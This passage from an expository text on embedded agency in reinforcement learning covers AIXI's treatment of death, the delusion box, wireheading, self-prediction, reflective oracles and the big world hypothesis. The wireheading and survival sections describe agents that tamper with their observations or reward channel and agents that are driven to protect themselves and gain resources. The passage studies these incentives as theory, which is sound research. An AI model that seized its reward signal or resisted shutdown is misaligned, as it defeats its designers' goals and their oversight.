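An animal that forages in a dangerous place risks the body and brain it makes its decisions with. The agent in an MDP takes no such risk, because its policy is a mathematical function with no location or hardware, and its only contact with the environment is to send actions and receive observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic, because they seem to be made of different stuff from the world they act on. Their example is Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. Nothing in the game can hurt him or change how he thinks. Their other character, a robot called Emmy, is inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of it.

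### What the boundary leaves out

A designer can represent some damage to an agent by moving the boundary between agent and environment inwards. If the can-collecting robot may break a wheel on the stairs, the state can include the wheel's condition. If a fall may cross two wires, so that the robot goes left whenever it chooses right, the state can include the fault, and the transition probabilities can swap the effects of the two actions. But this still assumes that whatever computes the policy works perfectly. The formalism cannot represent a fault in that computation as a change to the agent.

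The history-based formulation makes any process Markov by taking the whole history as the state, but an agent can use that state only if it remembers its history correctly. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats memory as part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. The paper shows that in some of these environments only a policy that truly randomises is optimal, whereas a finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

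An agent made of parts can also rewrite itself, which an MDP's policy can't do. It then has to judge whether a more capable successor will pursue the same goal, without being able to predict what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to visiting a new city, where people plan their route but not their steps. Standard decision theory helps little here because it assumes an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, including its own later choices.

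A world large enough to contain the agent may also contain copies of it, so that one decision procedure controls several bodies. It may also contain other agents as complex as the agent itself. AIXI cannot include such agents among its hypotheses, just as it cannot include itself. According to Demski and Garrabrant, AIXI's predictions would still be nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, but the existing proofs that it acts well assume that its prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Without that assumption, a Bayesian agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

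An agent that considers the boundary between itself and its environment may also act differently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents that account for their own vulnerability and limited resources will act to protect themselves and gain resources, even if nobody intended this.

### The end of the agent

Death turns out to have a place in AIXI already, though nobody put it there on purpose. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output at some point and run on in silence. AIXI can't exclude them all, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If ν is such a set of probabilities, h the history and a the latest action, the missing amount is

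L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. A policy chooses its next action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 comes from the formula for expected reward, not from a designer's choice, because a percept that never comes adds nothing to the sum.

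Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.6 per step, or jump off a cliff, after which it receives no more percepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 6 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that the range changes from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], staying is worth −4 and the agent jumps, because death is still worth 0, which is now the highest possible value instead of the lowest.

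If the agent always received a percept, the shift would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking would also stay the same if death were an explicit state whose reward shifted with the others, because jumping would then be worth −10. It reverses because the value of death stays at 0 while all the other values shift. The same effect kept the maze robot from leaving when every step earned +1. A designer who treats the zero point of reward as a convention unknowingly decides how much the agent should value its own survival.

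Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could keep an agent from improving itself without limit, because the agent would have a reason to end itself once it became capable enough to do so. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous in its own right. It would also be useful only until it found a way to die.

AIXI can become more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, even when its risk of dying stays the same. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, while a safe environment gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. If AIXI considers only these two environments and starts out thinking them equally likely, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous one by 0.9. The probability it assigns to the dangerous environment falls to 0.26 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty.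 By then the agent puts its risk of dying at the next step at about one in two thousand, although the true risk is still one in ten.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for any computable true environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. Only its death could have been evidence of a higher risk, and it can't learn from that. An onlooker with the same prior who watched the same agent survive would reach the same estimate, so AIXI isn't reasoning incorrectly, but the onlooker could also watch other agents die.

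Caution prevents this false confidence. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An agent that never goes near the cliff has the same experience whether or not the fall would kill it, so it continues to believe that the fall might.

### Control of the reward signal

An agent inside the world can die, and it can also reach the equipment that delivers its reward. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains, and researchers now call it wireheading when any agent takes control of its own reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a version of this problem for agents modelled on AIXI.

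In Ring and Orseau's thought experiment, everything the world sends to the agent passes through a delusion box. The box changes nothing at first, but each of the agent's actions has one part that acts on the world and another that is a program for the box to run. The agent can therefore replace its observations with any others it chooses. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think such a box likely exists, and they ask which of four agents would use it.

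- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of its observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It has a built-in test that its observations must pass once, the sooner the better. It programs the box to produce observations that pass.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
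- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It does not keep using the box, because its own program can't teach it anything about the world behind the box.

The first agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it would earn honestly if there is one. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the real task takes ten steps and the box can fake success in three, it will cheat once P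 exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.008.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards the box as a precise analogy to the rats only for the reinforcement-learning agent, because the other agents have no reward signal to seize. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward and can still observe everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer see their real environment.

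This matters in the second half of the paper, where the agents can die because the environment can read and rewrite their programs. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show only zeros. A perfectly informed reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward exactly as long as its program is intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, whatever task its designers had in mind.

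Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their case against the other three agents is fairly strong, though most of it consists of informal arguments, which the paper distinguishes from proofs. Their recommendation is weaker, because someone who wants clean floors or a cure for a disease has little use for an agent that seeks only information. The agent resists the box because of this goal, which few designers share.

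An MDP can easily describe the box by treating tampering as an action with a reward of 1, but the designer wanted that reward to be 0. The Markov Reward Theorem covers the numbers that Alice sends, not whether Bob receives them. Unlike an agent outside the world, one inside it may find that controlling the channel is easier than doing what Alice wants.

### Valuing the world instead of the signal

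One repair is to replace the agent's reward signal with a function that scores predicted outcomes. Suppose honest work produces a signal of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the designer, while tampering produces a signal of 1 and is worth 0. An agent that maximises the signal tampers. An agent that scores the predicted outcome of each plan with the designer's function works, because work scores 0.6 and tampering scores 0. It would also reject a plan to replace the function with one that always returns 1, because its present function gives that plan a low score. The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind in 2011. Demski and Garrabrant write that "the problem vanishes" with this change, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent may work against each attempt to stop it from wireheading.

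Having an agent evaluate outcomes itself removes its incentive to tamper with its observations only if the evaluation function depends on the right information. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent evaluates outcomes itself, but it still uses the delusion box, which lets it alter its observations, because its test depends on observations alone. A function of the whole history, including actions, could give a low score to any history in which the agent reprogrammed the box, but the designer would have to know in advance which actions do that.

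A function of the state of the world would avoid the difficulty, but the agent never observes that state directly. It has to infer the state with a learned model, and the designer has to specify which part of the model corresponds to, say, a drink can. If the agent later learns a better model, that model may have no part that corresponds to a drink can. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis, and point out that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, not at the level of atoms and quarks.

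If nobody can write the function down, the agent could learn it from people, but then its score depends on those people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent that tries to satisfy whatever preferences people have could do very well by giving it to them. They also describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that separates feedback about a state from the state itself. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for a state comes from that state, so if the agent has tampered with the signal there, the corrupted signal is its only evidence of the state's value. If information about a state's value also comes from other states, the agent can learn the correct values even when some of the feedback is corrupt.

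These repairs all keep a scalar utility but change where it comes from, so wireheading is not evidence that goals need several numbers. It does count against the part of Sutton's hypothesis that describes reward as a signal the agent receives.

### Predicting one's own actions

An embedded agent's choices are events in its world, so a complete model of the world would predict them. This makes it hard to compare options. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain that it will take the $5. The expected value of taking the $10 is then an average over cases with a total probability of zero, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

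Using logic doesn't avoid the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5.
2. The first half of S would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true.
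3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

A universal mixture at least avoids dividing by zero, because it gives every action some probability. Hutter had raised the possibility of treating AIXI's actions as random variables with a universal distribution, like its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work this out and call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that produce the whole history, actions included. If M is the mixture of these programs, the probability of the next percept e after history h and action a is

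M(e | h, a) = M(h, a, e) / M(h, a)

In ordinary AIXI, a program gains weight in the agent's beliefs only by predicting percepts well, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions.

Suppose two programs are equally likely so far. The first predicts that the agent will press left with probability 0.9 and receive a reward of 1 whichever button it presses. The second predicts left with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 either way. Neither button affects the reward, and ordinary AIXI values both buttons at 0.5. Joint AIXI values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1, because it treats pressing left as evidence for the first program. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which favors actions that are evidence of good outcomes even if they don't cause them, whereas causal decision theory counts only what an action causes.

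Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where each action is one bit and the percept is a copy of it. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts falls to zero. By contrast, ordinary AIXI's mixture contains the copying program, so it always assigns the run at least that program's initial weight.

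The proof adapts an earlier result about predicting selected bits of a sequence, such as the labels in a stream of pictures and labels. When the pictures follow no rule, a universal predictor of the whole stream can fail to predict the labels, even if the labels follow a simple rule. In this proof, actions take the place of the pictures, and no program can generate a sequence of actions that causes the failure.

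Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes this. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.1 to the wrong one, leaving 0.3 unassigned, rescaling gives about 0.86 and 0.14. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions are.

Rescaling preserves the ratio between the two bits' probabilities, so in the copying environment the wrong bit's probability must already have been approaching zero relative to the correct bit's before rescaling. In the long run, then, the probability that the correct bit lacked was assigned to neither bit. Under Martin and colleagues' interpretation of this missing probability, joint AIXI fails here because it never stops expecting to die.

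Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments, but they haven't ruled it out. Their negative result assumes the worst possible actions, because AIXI's choices come from a process outside its own hypotheses. The real joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it may never produce a sequence that causes the failure. So nobody has shown that it behaves badly in the copying environment, or that the rescaled version behaves well anywhere. Even an agent that correctly predicts the results of the actions it takes may choose badly, because it may be wrong about actions it never tries.

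### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

Making AIXI's hypotheses powerful enough to include agents like itself doesn't obviously help, because an agent seems to need even more power to reason about those hypotheses. If two players each run the other's program to predict what it will do, neither ever finishes.

A reflective oracle stops this regress. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability above one half and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

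Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use these oracles to solve a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who learn by Bayes' rule can learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Their class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, players with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

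The result also extends to players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They do this instead of simply maximising expected reward under their current beliefs, which can lead them to explore too little.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though one can't tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But an agent with such an oracle still has unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would approach improving itself. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify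 in general, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and it updates the second by observing its own actions. It then chooses the action with the highest expected return, assuming it will later act as it predicts. This replaces AIXI's search through all future plans with a single step. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares it to how practical learning methods gradually refine their value estimates.

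Doubt about its own future actions can lead an agent to choose a smaller reward. Suppose turning left gives a reward of 1, and turning right gives 2 if the agent then takes the correct next step and 0 otherwise. AIXI would turn right, because it can count on taking that step. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30% chance of taking it, the expected reward for turning right is 0.6, so the agent turns left and never finds out what it would have done after turning right.

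The original argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI needed an extra condition about behaviour off the agent's usual path, and assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies the second assumption, but noted that nobody had shown the first to hold for any class. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a result for Self-AIXI without such special conditions. Their main subject is a different agent, AIQI, which predicts the return from each action directly, without a model of its environment, and acts at random a small fraction of the time. In the long run, its expected return is within a chosen margin ε of the best it could still achieve. No deterministic policy can meet this standard for margins below 1/4, so some randomness is necessary. As with BayesExp, an agent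 can also meet the standard by walking into a trap. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the returns it predicts depend on its own future actions.

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so evidence about one doesn't change its beliefs about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so their own actions are evidence about other agents that resemble them. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, which joint AIXI can't do.

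The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. In one version, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the other copy makes the same choice with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. Two agents that reason this way get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

 

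Critics of evidential reasoning would reply that the agent's choice doesn't change what its twin does. This reply seems weak for exact copies, because two identical programs that receive the same input can't end up with one cooperating and the other defecting. The reply is stronger for agents that are merely similar, because the link between their choices may fail exactly when one of them reasons about exploiting it.

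The framework also gives agents a reason to expect such similarity. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes with similar agents until there is evidence against them. The paper proves that its agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs could be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

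All these agents still do their thinking outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go furthest in the other direction and let the environment compute the agent. Let πₜ be the contents at step t of the part of the world that counts as the agent, ρ the probabilities with which the world develops, u a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ the weight of step t. The value of a history is then

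V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Unlike the Bellman equation for V⋆, this equation has no maximum over actions, because the world's dynamics determine everything that happens after the start. The designer makes the only choice, picking the best initial program of at most some fixed length. In one example, the world is a grid of cells that change by simple rules, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. The best initial program protects the heart longest on average, and it need not represent that goal.

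The equation covers damage, self-modification, limited computing time and death without special provisions. It also raises questions that don't arise in an MDP, such as which part of the world is the agent once the two have begun to mix. But it gives no guidance on how to find the best program. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence, and Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside. The theory is therefore still dualistic, though it now places the designer outside the world instead of the agent.

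| Agent | Predicts its own actions | Its own policy is among its hypotheses | What computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | no | an unlimited machine outside the world |
| Joint AIXI | yes, together with percepts | no | the same |
| Self-AIXI | yes, separately from percepts | yes, with a reflective oracle | the same, plus the oracle |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | yes, together with percepts | yes, with a reflective oracle | the same, plus the oracle |
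| Space-time embedded agent | only if this helps it | not required | the environment |

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett objects to an assumption behind the whole approach, that intelligence can be attributed to software alone. Bennett argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett calls the assumption computational dualism because it repeats the old division between mind and body, with software as the mind. Leike and Hutter's result that Υ depends on the reference machine supports this argument. Reflective oracles don't remove the dependence, because the agents that use them still start from a prior over programs.

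Bennett's alternative describes agent and environment together, as relations between the states of a single world, and treats intelligence as the ability to generalise and adapt within it. This makes claims about performance less dependent on an arbitrary interpreter, but it gives up the separation between agent and environment that let Hutter define an agent without describing its body.

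## A world larger than the agent

An agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, usually by a wide margin. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their statement that such an agent can't fully perceive the state of the world, or represent the value or best action for every state. It has to make sound decisions from a limited understanding.

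Under the hypothesis, the world may have a Markov state and an optimal policy, but the agent lacks the memory to store that policy. The best fixed policy it can store may be much worse than one it keeps revising.

### A signal that keeps changing

Suppose an agent has to predict a signal that is 0 for 100 steps, then 1 for 100 steps, and so on. Its penalty at each step is the squared difference between its guess and the signal. If the agent must guess the same number every time, the best is 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 per step. If it instead repeats the last value it saw, it errs only when the signal switches, and its average penalty is 0.01.

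If a step counter adds the position in the 200-step cycle to the state, the environment is an ordinary MDP whose rules never change, and a fixed policy predicts every value of the signal correctly. Without the counter, the signal seems to come from a changing world. The same fix solved the door task, and for one signal it needs only 8 bits of memory.

Now suppose the agent has 1,000 bits of memory and there are 1,000 such signals, which switch at unrelated times. Keeping exact time for one signal takes 8 bits, so the agent can do this for only 125. If it guesses 0.5 for the other 875, its average penalty is about 0.22. If it instead uses one bit per signal to remember the last value, the average is 0.01. A larger agent could keep exact time for all 1,000, but the hypothesis is that the real world always has more signals than the agent can track this way.

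Whether the agent that repeats the last value is learning depends on what counts as a policy. If each policy is a constant guess, the agent never stops switching between policies. If a policy can depend on the last observation, "repeat it" is a single fixed policy and the agent has nothing more to learn. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) adopts a 2023 definition by David Abel and others, under which a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. By that definition, the same signal can pose a continual learning problem for one design of agent and not for another.

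*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) uses an economic model to show that an agent's absolute size matters less than how fast its memory grows relative to the number of possible states of the world. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the loss from limited memory goes to zero. If it grows no faster, the agent effectively ignores almost all of the states, however it updates its memory. Under a further assumption about how likely the states are, its performance eventually gets worse, even though it has more memory in total.

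*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), under which models converge on the same representation of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. If that is right, an agent trained on enough varied tasks might work in the real world without further learning. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can know the rules of its world without knowing the world's current state. For example, it could know that every signal has a 200-step cycle but lack the memory to track where all of them are in their cycles.

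### No standard agent, and no end to learning

Nothing in the tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) represents the size of the agent, so the big world hypothesis can't be stated in those terms. This illustrates what *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls the environment spotlight, the field's habit of modelling environments instead of agents. Researchers can use an MDP or one of its variants as a standard model of an environment, but they have no equivalent for agents. Q-learning can't fill that role because it is only one of many procedures an agent might follow. The paper argues that without a standard model of an agent, researchers struggle even to define the difference between agents that use a model of their environment and agents that don't. AIXI is a precise model of an agent, but it has unlimited memory and computing power, which makes it a poor standard for agents with limited amounts of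 both.

The paper's other criticism is that the field treats an agent's learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. This view follows naturally from the mathematics, because every finite MDP has at least one optimal deterministic policy. A backgammon program, for example, plays a vast number of games, reaches a good policy and then no longer needs to learn. Sutton and Barto's textbook doesn't require this view. They write that an agent always tries to increase its reward, and that trying to maximise a quantity doesn't mean ever reaching its maximum.

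Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend that researchers drop both assumptions, look for axioms and general laws about agents, and study learning as endless adaptation. This is a modest change of emphasis, since they still count agents in MDPs as an important special case. They leave open the harder problem of how to judge an agent that has no optimal policy to approach.

### Judging an agent by the situations it reaches

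Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that four foundations of reinforcement learning are unsuitable for agents that never stop learning, and offer a replacement for each.

| Foundation they reject | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The MDP and the assumptions that usually come with it | A history process |
| The aim of producing a finished policy or value function | Behaviour in response to experience |
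| Evaluation by the expected sum of rewards | Hindsight rationality |
| Test tasks that restart in episodes | Tasks with no clear Markov state and no restart |

These foundations support one another, which makes it hard to replace just one. For example, researchers who want a finished policy need an environment where an optimal policy exists and an agent can find it, and tasks that restart help with both. But the real world doesn't restart. A person who has read a sentence can't return to the state of not having read it. An agent in the real world can't start repeatedly from the same point, so nobody can estimate its expected total reward by averaging over many attempts.

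A history process is a history-based environment e, with no Markov assumption. Bowling and Elelimy add that whatever remains after a history h is itself an environment:

eₕ(h′, a) = e(h·h′, a)

An agent passes through a series of environments, one for each step of its life. It has a limited set of internal states, a fixed set of policies that choose actions based on those states, and a learning rule σ that selects one of these policies based on the agent's experience so far.

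An MDP can still describe a world larger than the agent, since any history process becomes an MDP if the state is the whole history. Bowling and Elelimy object to the assumptions that accompany the formalism, such as finitely many states and the ability to return to earlier ones, so they don't expect POMDPs to resolve their concerns.

Hindsight rationality comes from the study of strategic games. It uses deviations, each of which is a rule φ that replaces every policy the agent might select with some other policy. The agent's regret for not using φ is

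ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ] )

where t runs from 1 to T and Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from step t to step t + H. The horizon H is long enough that later rewards hardly matter. At each step, the formula takes the history hₜ that the agent has actually reached and asks how much more reward it could expect by applying φ from then on. It then averages the answers. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero in every environment. (A negative regret means that the agent does better than the deviation, so it is no cause for complaint.)

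For the changing signal, suppose the reward is minus the penalty and the discount factor is 0.9, so that the weights on future rewards add up to about 10. The average value is then −5 for always guessing 0, −2.5 for always guessing 0.5, and −0.1 for repeating the signal's last value.

| What the agent does | Regret for not always guessing 0.5 | Regret for not repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|
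| always guesses 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| always guesses 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| repeats the last value | −2.4 | 0 |

If the only available policies are constant guesses, an agent that always guesses 0.5 has no regret here, although it learns nothing. The same agent would have regret if the signal were always 1, so requiring low regret in every environment does force an agent to learn. But how much it must learn depends on the set of policies, which the designer chooses. Adding a policy that repeats the last value makes low regret much harder to achieve.

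Bowling and Elelimy respond to the objection that nobody can know what an agent would have earned by acting differently. They reply that an agent can estimate this if it randomises enough. If it takes an action with probability 0.2 and the deviation always takes that action, the agent gives the result five times the weight whenever it takes the action. This works in principle but can be very slow. If the agent randomises separately at each of ten steps, a run that matches the deviation throughout has a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, and occurs only about once in that many runs.

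They also consider the objection that a deviation would have led the agent into different situations. Their measure deliberately ignores this, because it covers only what the agent should have preferred in the situations it actually reached. They defend this as a meaningful question and note that some other reinforcement learning methods make the same choice. However, it means that an agent can do well on the measure despite an early disaster. In Hutter's heaven and hell example, every policy earns 0 once the agent is in hell, so the agent incurs regret only for its first action, and its average regret goes to zero.

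Bowling and Elelimy accept the objection that their measure doesn't rank agents. Two agents that act differently reach different situations, so lower regret doesn't make one better than the other. The agent in heaven and the agent in hell both end up with no regret, though anyone would rather be the agent in heaven. Bowling and Elelimy think a partial ranking may be possible, but accept that comparisons on benchmark tasks may still need expected discounted reward. Their measure is better suited to checking whether an agent adapts well to the situations it meets.

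Their proposal keeps scalar reward. They assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five axioms of the Markov Reward Theorem, which Bowling helped to prove, and both terms of the regret formula are expected sums of discounted reward. Someone can therefore accept the big world hypothesis and stop searching for an optimal policy while still holding the reward hypothesis.

### An agent simulated by its environment

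Bowling and Elelimy leave the agent outside its environment and give it a limited set of policies. Other researchers have limited an agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary, and that they prevent researchers from improving an agent by making it larger. They instead put the agent inside a universal computer, so that an agent of any size faces a bigger world.

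Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, is an example of a world larger than the agent. The next colour of each cell depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite these simple rules, the grid can simulate any computer program. An agent in this world is a program that runs on a finite patch of the grid. Some cells in the patch hold its inputs, some hold its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state. A patch with n internal cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so it can't produce every sequence of inputs and outputs. A larger patch can produce more of these sequences, but still not all of them.

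Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a POMDP if its input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that affect its internal state over some number of steps. The rest of the grid is the hidden state, the inputs are the observations and the outputs are the actions. The POMDP has infinitely many states, but they are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) because only finitely many cells are non-blank in any state.

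This partly answers the objection that the standard formalism needs an agent made of different stuff from its world. Here the agent consists of the same cells as everything else, and the POMDP still describes its situation correctly. But the proof assumes that the world can affect the inside of the agent only through the agent's inputs. This assumption excludes most of the problems that make embedded agents difficult, such as an environment that rewrites an agent's memory or changes its internal wiring.

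The conclusion is also rather weak, because a POMDP with infinitely many states can describe almost any process. The conclusion doesn't determine what a patch of n cells should do, or even require a reward, and the best policy for the POMDP may need more memory than the patch has. So the proof justifies the formalism as a description of what the agent faces, but we can infer little from that description about an agent of limited size.

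To give the agent something to pursue, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces them when given the past ones. If the future behaviour is all zeros, both terms are small, and if it is coin flips unrelated to the past, both are large. Interactivity, the difference between the terms, is near zero in either case. It is high only if the future is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continual adaptation, a thesis they describe as speculative.

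An agent that stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them repeatedly is a simple counterexample to that thesis. Describing its next round of output takes a program of about 1,000 bits if the past output is unavailable, but only a short copying program if it is available. The agent's interactivity is therefore close to 1,000 bits, even though it never adapts to anything.

The practical version of interactivity avoids this problem by replacing K, which is incomputable, with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. Interactivity is then the total squared error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total it makes if it continues to learn. For instance, suppose the signal from before has just switched to 0 and the predictor can only make a constant guess. Frozen at 0, it makes a total squared error of 100 over the next 200 steps. If it keeps learning and always guesses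 the last value it saw, it errs only at the two switches in that period, for a total of 2, so the interactivity is 98.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks this second kind of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second part is nearly true by definition, because a predictor that stops learning has zero interactivity. The result gives researchers a task that always requires learning, but it doesn't establish that agents with other goals, such as winning at chess or delivering parcels, must also keep learning forever.

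One experiment compared two neural networks as the agent's policy. The agent observed only its own actions, so to sustain its interactivity it had to choose actions that its predictor couldn't yet predict but could learn to predict. One policy was a deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. The other had the usual nonlinear steps, of a type called ReLU. The linear network sustained its interactivity with actions that followed a slowly changing wave. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. Widening the linear network helped a little, and adding layers helped a lot.

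This agrees with other evidence that nonlinear networks can gradually lose their ability to learn, which linear networks seem to avoid. But the result comes from only one artificial task, and the predictor was also linear, which may have favoured a linear policy. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that an agent that sustains high interactivity could also learn to maximise reward in tasks that demand no more interactivity, but they don't test this.

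### Learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues observe that developers of commercial systems usually train an agent, fix its policy and release it, then retrain it when its performance declines. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, both competed with fixed policies. Behdin and colleagues argue that a released agent should keep learning if it is too limited to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal.

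They accept that some agents don't need this. A program has solved checkers, for instance, so more learning can't improve its results. But they give four reasons why the world may differ from an agent's training:

- The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like.
- It changes for other reasons, such as the seasons or wear on a robot's joints.
- People change the agent's goals.
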